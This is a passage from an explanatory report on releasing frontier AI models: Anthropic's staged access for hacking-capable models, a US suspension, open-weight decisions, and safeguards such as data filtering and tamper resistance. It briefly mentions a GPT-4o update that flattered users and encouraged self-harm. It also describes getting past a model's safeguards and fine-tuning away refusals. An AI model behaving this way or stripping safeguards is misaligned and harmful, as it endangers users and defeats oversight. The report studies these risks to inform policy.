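Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, gives counts of flaws reported and repaired by 22 May. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, analysed Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. His employer sells data on software flaws.

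| | 22 May | Almost five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Repaired | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 8%, by the ledger |

Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard, and suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and without enough review. Even the higher figure is less than 2% of the suspected flaws.

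Many of those suspected flaws will turn out to be harmless. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 that the model rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Garrity later found a similar gap. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

A shortage of people limited how quickly flaws were fixed. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to repair it. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the contrast suggests that open-source projects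 needed more reviewers at least as much as a better model.

Waiting also has risks. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, so can attackers. Reports of most flaws on Anthropic's list had not yet reached anyone who could fix them.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. Software companies conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so the deadline had not passed for flaws found since the announcement. Some customers had tried Fable early, but Anthropic then released it to the general public in one step.

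The case for moving so soon depended on the safeguards. Filters passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, as in the later Fable 5.1. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic set the filters to be overcautious, but they still intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards.

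Safety was only one reason for the launch schedule. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so it limited how long subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost.

Anthropic later relaxed some of its restrictions. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update that substantially reduced false alarms from Fable 5's biology safeguards. On 6 October the company opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to approved applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) confirms that the two are again the same underlying model.

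The temporary stage has thus become a lasting division. The public can use the newest model, but only approved applicants can use it with fewer restrictions on hacking or biology.

### The government as the first stage

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that could add the US government to the start of this sequence. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials were to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", which may be long before its public release. The government can help to choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory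 licensing.

Early critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the structure was sound but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it gave the executive broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the government used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

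The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had reported getting past Fable's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the method gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warns that the same standard would halt nearly every new frontier model, because no company can prevent all jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

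This is Anthropic's account, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It is therefore hard to tell whether officials overreacted or knew something they did not disclose.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Although it had fewer safeguards, Mythos 5 came back before Fable, which makes sense if the main worry was who could use it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported method but interrupted more routine programming. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

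The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. But that power is crude when nobody has agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify using it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

OpenAI was affected almost immediately. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

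The argument is persuasive, though a normal licensing system at least has published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with other governments. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

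### Who gets in, and for how long it helps

Anthropic chose its partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do. This rule is reasonable, but it favours large organisations. About 200 partners had access in early June, while Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced tools. A small hospital or software company outside the group benefits only if its suppliers are in the group and it installs their fixes.

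Early access can also be a commercial advantage. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors had no access to the model. The risk of favouritism grows when politicians help choose who gets access. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly admitting the Republican National Committee before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if the list of participants and the selection criteria are secret.

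Each new partner also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder or a dishonest employee misuse its access, the probability of at least one case in a year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but the way risk grows with the number of partners shows why Anthropic requires them to meet security standards before they get access. Misuse of an account is less serious than theft of the weights, since the company can close the account.

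A leaked list of unrepaired flaws would be harder to contain. For some of its early findings, Anthropic published only a hash, a short number computed from the description of the flaw. This gives attackers no help while the flaw remains open. Once it is repaired, the company can release the description and use the hash to prove that the text has not changed.

Staged access helps for a limited time because a cautious company cannot delay its competitors' releases. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that government limits on US releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. The risk seems small for a delay of twelve days, such as GPT-5.6's, but it would grow if every new model had to wait for months.

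### Whether staging adds anything to good testing

Some sceptics think staging is mostly unnecessary for hosted models if a developer does everything else well. They argue that most new models are only slightly more capable than existing ones, so a small first group of users has little to discover. A good developer will also have measured the model's dangerous capabilities and allowed for its tests having underestimated them. With strong safeguards and close monitoring, it can catch problems after a general release, so a delay only keeps a useful product from people.

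The usual reply is that no developer does all of this well. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk from its models. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the government learned of a way around them within three days of release. Even if that method was as harmless as Anthropic maintains, the tests missed it. Mythos Preview also improved on its predecessors more than most new models do, at least in writing exploits, so the public's experience with earlier models was a poor guide to its effects.

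Time for repairs is valuable however good the developer's own tests and monitoring are. A developer may know exactly what its model can do to OpenBSD, but OpenBSD stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. Perfect safeguards on Fable also wouldn't protect anyone from a competitor's model without them.

The sceptics are probably right about a modest upgrade with well-tested safeguards. For a large jump in capability, staging is worth its drawbacks if defenders can use the time. In 2026 they could use only part of it, because Mythos found flaws far faster than people could check and repair them. Another month of restricted access would probably have helped open-source software less than paying more people to review reports and write patches.

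## Deciding whether to publish the weights

In June 2026 Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users within hours because it controlled access to the weights. A developer cannot do this after publishing a model's weights.

### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a release it could not undo in the same way. By early 2026 people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

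The developer also can't see what people do with copies they run on their own machines. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that many people run open-weight models on commercial hosting services. These services know which model each customer is using, so a developer can arrange some monitoring with them.

Publishing the weights also lets users remove the safeguards, and once one person has done so, others can use the modified model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. Some developers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them, which can also weaken refusals, but those developers can inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

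Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military work anyway.

### What publication makes possible

Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, because a chat window shows them only the answers. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that has published two models (Inkling and Inkling-Small), gives an example in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Researchers learned from open weights that refusal training is shallow and mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which is useful to developers of hosted models too. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment after a company would have retired a hosted model. But they don't reveal the training data, so a researcher who finds a bias may be unable to trace its source.

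Privacy is a simpler benefit, since a hospital or bank that runs the model itself does not have to send its records to anyone. Open weights also lower costs. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices for rented chips, and a start-up that adapts those models does not have to pay for that training again. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, which should push the price towards the cost of running it. The open-model newsletter Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a given task. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025 were open-weight.

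The wider economic benefit of publishing weights is plausible but poorly measured. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of open-weight models and had to infer their value from research on open-source software and open science. Open weights do little to reduce concentration among the companies that make AI chips.

The last benefit of publishing the weights is that it spreads control over how a model behaves. The developer of a hosted model alone decides what it will discuss or refuse, for every user in every country. Anyone can change an open-weight model to follow different rules, so a government or a minority-language newspaper does not have to accept the views of one foreign company. The main risk is that people can also use this freedom to remove the model's refusals.

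Openness may also make AI systems more varied. Kapoor and colleagues expect companies to customise open models heavily, so fewer products will share the same faults. Tse and colleagues worry instead that a flaw in a popular open model will spread to everything built on it, and that nobody will be able to force an update. Which effect is larger depends on how much people change the models they download.

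### Marginal risk as a procedure

A model's dangerous uses alone do not settle whether to publish its weights, because people may already be able to do the same things by other means. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess marginal risk, the risk that publishing the weights adds. Their procedure has six steps, and one of their examples is sexual images of real people made without consent.

1. **Name the threat, including who would carry it out.** The makers are typically individuals or online groups who target public figures and people they know.
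2. **Describe the existing risk.** People have long faked such images with photo-editing software, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Little prevents people from making the images, but platforms can remove them, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can adapt open image generators to depict a particular person, and people without editing skills can then use the adapted version. The developer of a hosted generator can block such requests. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
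5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** Many of these generators run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is hopeless. Action against versions made for this purpose, and against the images, is more feasible.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** Even if every future model had perfect safeguards, people could continue to misuse the ones already published.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They applied the same steps to automated searches for software flaws and found that the added risk was low. But they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, which was reasonable in February 2024. In 2026 Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them, so anyone relying on the 2024 conclusion would have to repeat the analysis.

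Kapoor and colleagues also used the procedure to check seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six incomplete. One of the six was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an influential early case for caution. It accepted that openness had usually benefited software and AI, but argued that some models likely to appear soon could be so dangerous that developers should not publish them, at least at first, and should pursue the benefits of openness by other means. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the paper's discussion of cyberattacks did not establish how much risk open models added, but they did not claim that its conclusion was wrong.

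Three years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations still don't complete the first step, which is to systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Even a complete analysis is not enough to decide whether to publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

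### How each release becomes the next baseline

Once a developer has published a model, its abilities are part of what people can already do, and the next developer will measure added risk from that higher level. Suppose that every developer may publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Each release looks like a small step, but after ten of them the permitted danger has risen by 1.05<sup>10</sup> − 1, or 63%, and after twenty by 165%. No developer has broken the rule. (Danger has no such convenient unit in practice, which makes a gradual rise even harder to notice.)

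The OECD warns against relying on marginal assessments alone, because small increases in risk can add up across releases, which it calls the "boiling frog" effect. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the total increase as well as the increase from the latest release.

In principle, a developer could solve the problem by refusing to publish any model above a fixed limit of danger, whatever others had released. But if a competitor has already published such a model, keeping a similar one private may do little good, and the developer will be under pressure to abandon the limit.

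### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both an absolute limit and a relative comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested open-weight models in the form they were about to release, for example by counting refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a determined attacker would alter the model first. Their team at OpenAI therefore made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss it could and tested those.

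The imagined attacker had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with web access, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either version.

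In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of four main tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. The hacking version barely improved and still scored below o3. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

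The absolute limit was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or in hacking. On the relative question, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

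The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look worse than it should have, because the researchers did not retrain the others in the same way. The absolute result is less reassuring, since Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model. Staying below o3 also left only a narrow margin in biology, because o3 was itself close to the High level and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests (METR, 2025).

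METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight. The adopted recommendations include five of the six that METR considered most urgent, so the review improved the test. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them, so readers can't check how close the altered model came to them.

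METR also worked within tight limits. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the review. OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined. The test did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which others could then misuse. Yet such retraining is one of the main purposes of publishing weights.

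Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for measuring gpt-oss against a shifting baseline and without external oversight. The criticism of the baseline is right about the comparison with other open models. The criticism about oversight is too strong if it means that no outsiders were involved, but METR and the other outside reviewers had no power to stop the release. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

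Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, approves of combining the two limits but worries that one company after another can repeat the same reasoning. A bigger drawback, in Mowshowitz's view, is that Chinese companies could learn from the model's reasoning and narrow the American lead. The post also quotes more favourable outside experts, including the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the chance that people would later consider the model High at about 25% but still thought that publishing it made the world safer on balance.

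The test was a clear improvement on counting refusals, and Thinking Machines did something similar before publishing Inkling. It trained versions of its models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Thinking Machines noted that defenders already faced open models at least as strong in these areas. This is a sensible argument for one release, but releases justified this way also raise the baseline against which later models are judged.

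### Tiers, stages and openness by default

*Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 and posted again in February 2026, proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates more safety. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, much as approved scientists can access medical databases. Others could work with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some models might never be safe enough to publish at all.

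Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds, but do not suggest where to set them. Controlled downloads are the weakest part of the plan. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and the weights leaked almost immediately. A closed environment is safer, though it rules out some of the research and private uses that make open weights valuable.

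Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme with green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. They argue that the danger threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can attack them and no filter or account check reduces the risk. The threshold also depends on society's defences, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable next year if enough systems have been repaired.

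Thinking Machines emphasizes this last idea more. It would begin with hosted access for a small group, widen it to the public under monitoring, and perhaps publish the weights later, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. Before the weights were public, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's servers. This would give them many of the benefits of openness while letting the company watch for abuse. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. It admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step or what should stop the process.

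The case for openness by default puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model. Kapoor and colleagues' paper contains much of the best support for this view, though they do not argue for publishing everything. They found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and they warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because their safeguards also fail. The harm done by withholding a model is also easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the medical tool or safety discovery that the model would have made possible.

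| Approach | Basis for the decision | What happens to a risky model | Main unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers (Özcan and colleagues) | Demonstrated safety | Approved researchers get access, or nobody does | Where to set the thresholds |
| Zones (Tse and colleagues) | The model's danger and society's ability to absorb it | The developer restricts or suspends release | How to combine such different judgements |
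| Stages (Thinking Machines) | The evidence from each stage | It stays on the company's servers | How much evidence is enough |
| Openness by default | Proof of added risk | Restrictions apply only where someone has proved the risk | What to do if the proof comes after publication |

The last question in the table raises the most serious objection to openness by default, because publication can't be undone. Whether it is worth waiting depends partly on what the wait would reveal. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and does harm worth 50. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose also that waiting reduces the benefits to 9. If the wait is certain to reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer can publish only if it is safe, and the expected value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.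 If the wait reveals nothing, the expected value of publishing falls to 9 − 5 = 4.

Delaying release is useful only if someone learns something from the delay or uses the time to repair defences. For a model much less capable than existing open ones, there is little left to learn, and openness is a good default. The case for openness is much weaker for a model with new abilities in biology or hacking, because the first clear proof of danger might be a disaster.

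### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a delay achieves also depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published on 1 June, adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), published in August.

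The lag gives defenders a rough estimate of how long they have to prepare. If a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking ability, they should expect that anyone will be able to download a model with a similar ability within about half a year. Maintainers of open-source software repair flaws far too slowly to finish in that time. At the pace of Project Glasswing's first five months, they would need roughly two to five more years to repair the flaws Anthropic had already reported to them.

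Attackers can still exploit a flaw after it has been repaired if users have not yet received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI had put this model through a staged release with vetted security partners. Software companies therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws.

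Defenders can also run open-weight models on their own networks, adapt them to their own software and keep using them if a foreign supplier cuts off access. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws. But defenders don't necessarily benefit as much as attackers from access to the same model, because they have to repair every system, while an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired.

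The lag also shows what one company can achieve by withholding its weights. If the developer of the best closed model keeps its weights private, the public gets those capabilities about four months later than if it had published them. The developer can do the same with each new model, which gives defenders a head start every time.

A company whose model only matches the best open ones has much less influence. Competitors published models similar to gpt-oss within weeks, so OpenAI could hardly have delayed those capabilities for long by itself. One such company withholding its weights would change little, although all of them doing so would change a lot. Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data is a different kind of restraint, because it limits what the model learns rather than who can download it.

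### The law in the EU and China

A shared rule could solve this coordination problem, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism for acting on such a rule. British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but have not established when those restrictions would apply.

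Under the EU's AI Act, developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use, are exempt from some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for authorities and customers. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Whether or not the weights are public, developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

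The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor published weights. Özcan and colleagues explain that it emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Signatories promise to restrict or withdraw a model that is unacceptably risky, but for open weights this promise has its full effect only before publication.

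The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold that can miss smaller models that are unusually capable. According to the model card quoted by Mowshowitz, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Even if each chip had constantly performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about its maximum in a number format common in training, the total would be 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. So the model was probably below the threshold, although the altered version came close to o3 in biology. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, but it has to notice the model in time.

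China may soon have more influence over open weights, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Companies could get a simplified licence for open-source exports, and the controls would not apply to technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. The ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

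Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the final rules require a licence before a company publishes certain weights, China will have a checkpoint that the EU and the United States lack. Officials could use it to stop a dangerous release or to keep a commercially valuable model from foreign competitors.

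## Safeguards that must survive in downloadable weights

Most of the protections around a hosted model are separate programs on the developer's servers, not part of the weights. A filter checks requests and answers, and watermarking software influences the choice of each token. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also chooses the software that runs it, and that software can skip the filter and draw tokens directly from the model's probabilities. Many people will do this without thinking about it, because the program they use has no filter or watermark.

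Refusal training changes the weights, but OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss showed that further training can cut refusals to nearly zero. For more lasting protection, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to resist tampering. It can also train the model to produce watermarked text without separate watermarking code.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

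A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still contain a lot of information about them, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the model's training data didn't cover the subject, the attacker needs suitable data and more training to add that information.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. Researchers from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and amount of training, but the team first filtered the data for some of them.

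The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of the training documents had too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then sorted the rest into sensitive documents and ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

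The researchers measured the result with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of four answers scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

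O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either.

Even ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But that obstacle no longer protects the public once someone shares such a dataset or a model trained on it.

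The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all performed well. An agent with web search could find such material. The researchers reply that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. This is convincing when one paper contains the answer, but less so when a capable model has to find and combine many papers that a novice would not understand.

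The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. The developer could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and store it in a database that the model can search only in sessions with vetted scientists.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, and were not consistently harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small number of documents, but need no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

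These were small models that had not been trained to hold conversations, and answering multiple-choice questions is far from making a weapon. A frontier model might also work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose predecessor, K3, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot found the model got steadily better at hacking as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in post-training.

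Before the open release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company did not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond that of existing models. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws.

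The company then compared versions with and without the cuts. In its test, a model gets three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
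| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its 57-point gain over K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Removing lessons about hacking left the model able to hack, probably because finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as debugging a program. A developer can't filter out that skill without making the model worse at programming.

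The cuts may also have had less effect because they came late. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. The result is only weak evidence about what filtering could do if a developer used it throughout a large model's training. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much retraining it would take to restore the lost 9.5 points.

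On 8 December, after Moonshot had published the weights, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before the open model arrived.

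Moonshot did what it had promised, since closed models were already at least as capable. But attackers cannot freely use those models. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to approved users, while anyone can download K3.1 Pro. A better baseline for marginal risk is the models attackers could already download. DeepSeek's open-weight model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which favours the release, but K3.1 Pro went further than earlier open-weight models on AISI's longer attacks. The release may therefore have helped attackers little in exploiting one known flaw, but more in breaking into a whole network.

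Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, particularly organisations with old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison with and without filtering. That would be useful because a single score for a released model shows how dangerous it is but not whether the precautions made any difference.

### Training a model to resist tampering

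Another approach is to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover from a model that may have learned it. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model so that tampering is less effective. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes a dangerous subject but stays normal on harmless text.

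Existing safeguards have a poor record of surviving further training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which several hundred steps, and often fewer, undid them. One well-known method also made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated skills. In their own experiments, circuit breaking worked well on an unmodified model but quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it was there.

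The likely reason is that late training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it accessible again. This would also explain why filtering lasts longer, since a filtered model has much less knowledge to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen a filtered model by teaching it falsehoods. They had a Claude model rewrite the removed papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This gave no clear benefit, and the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous subject afterwards. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

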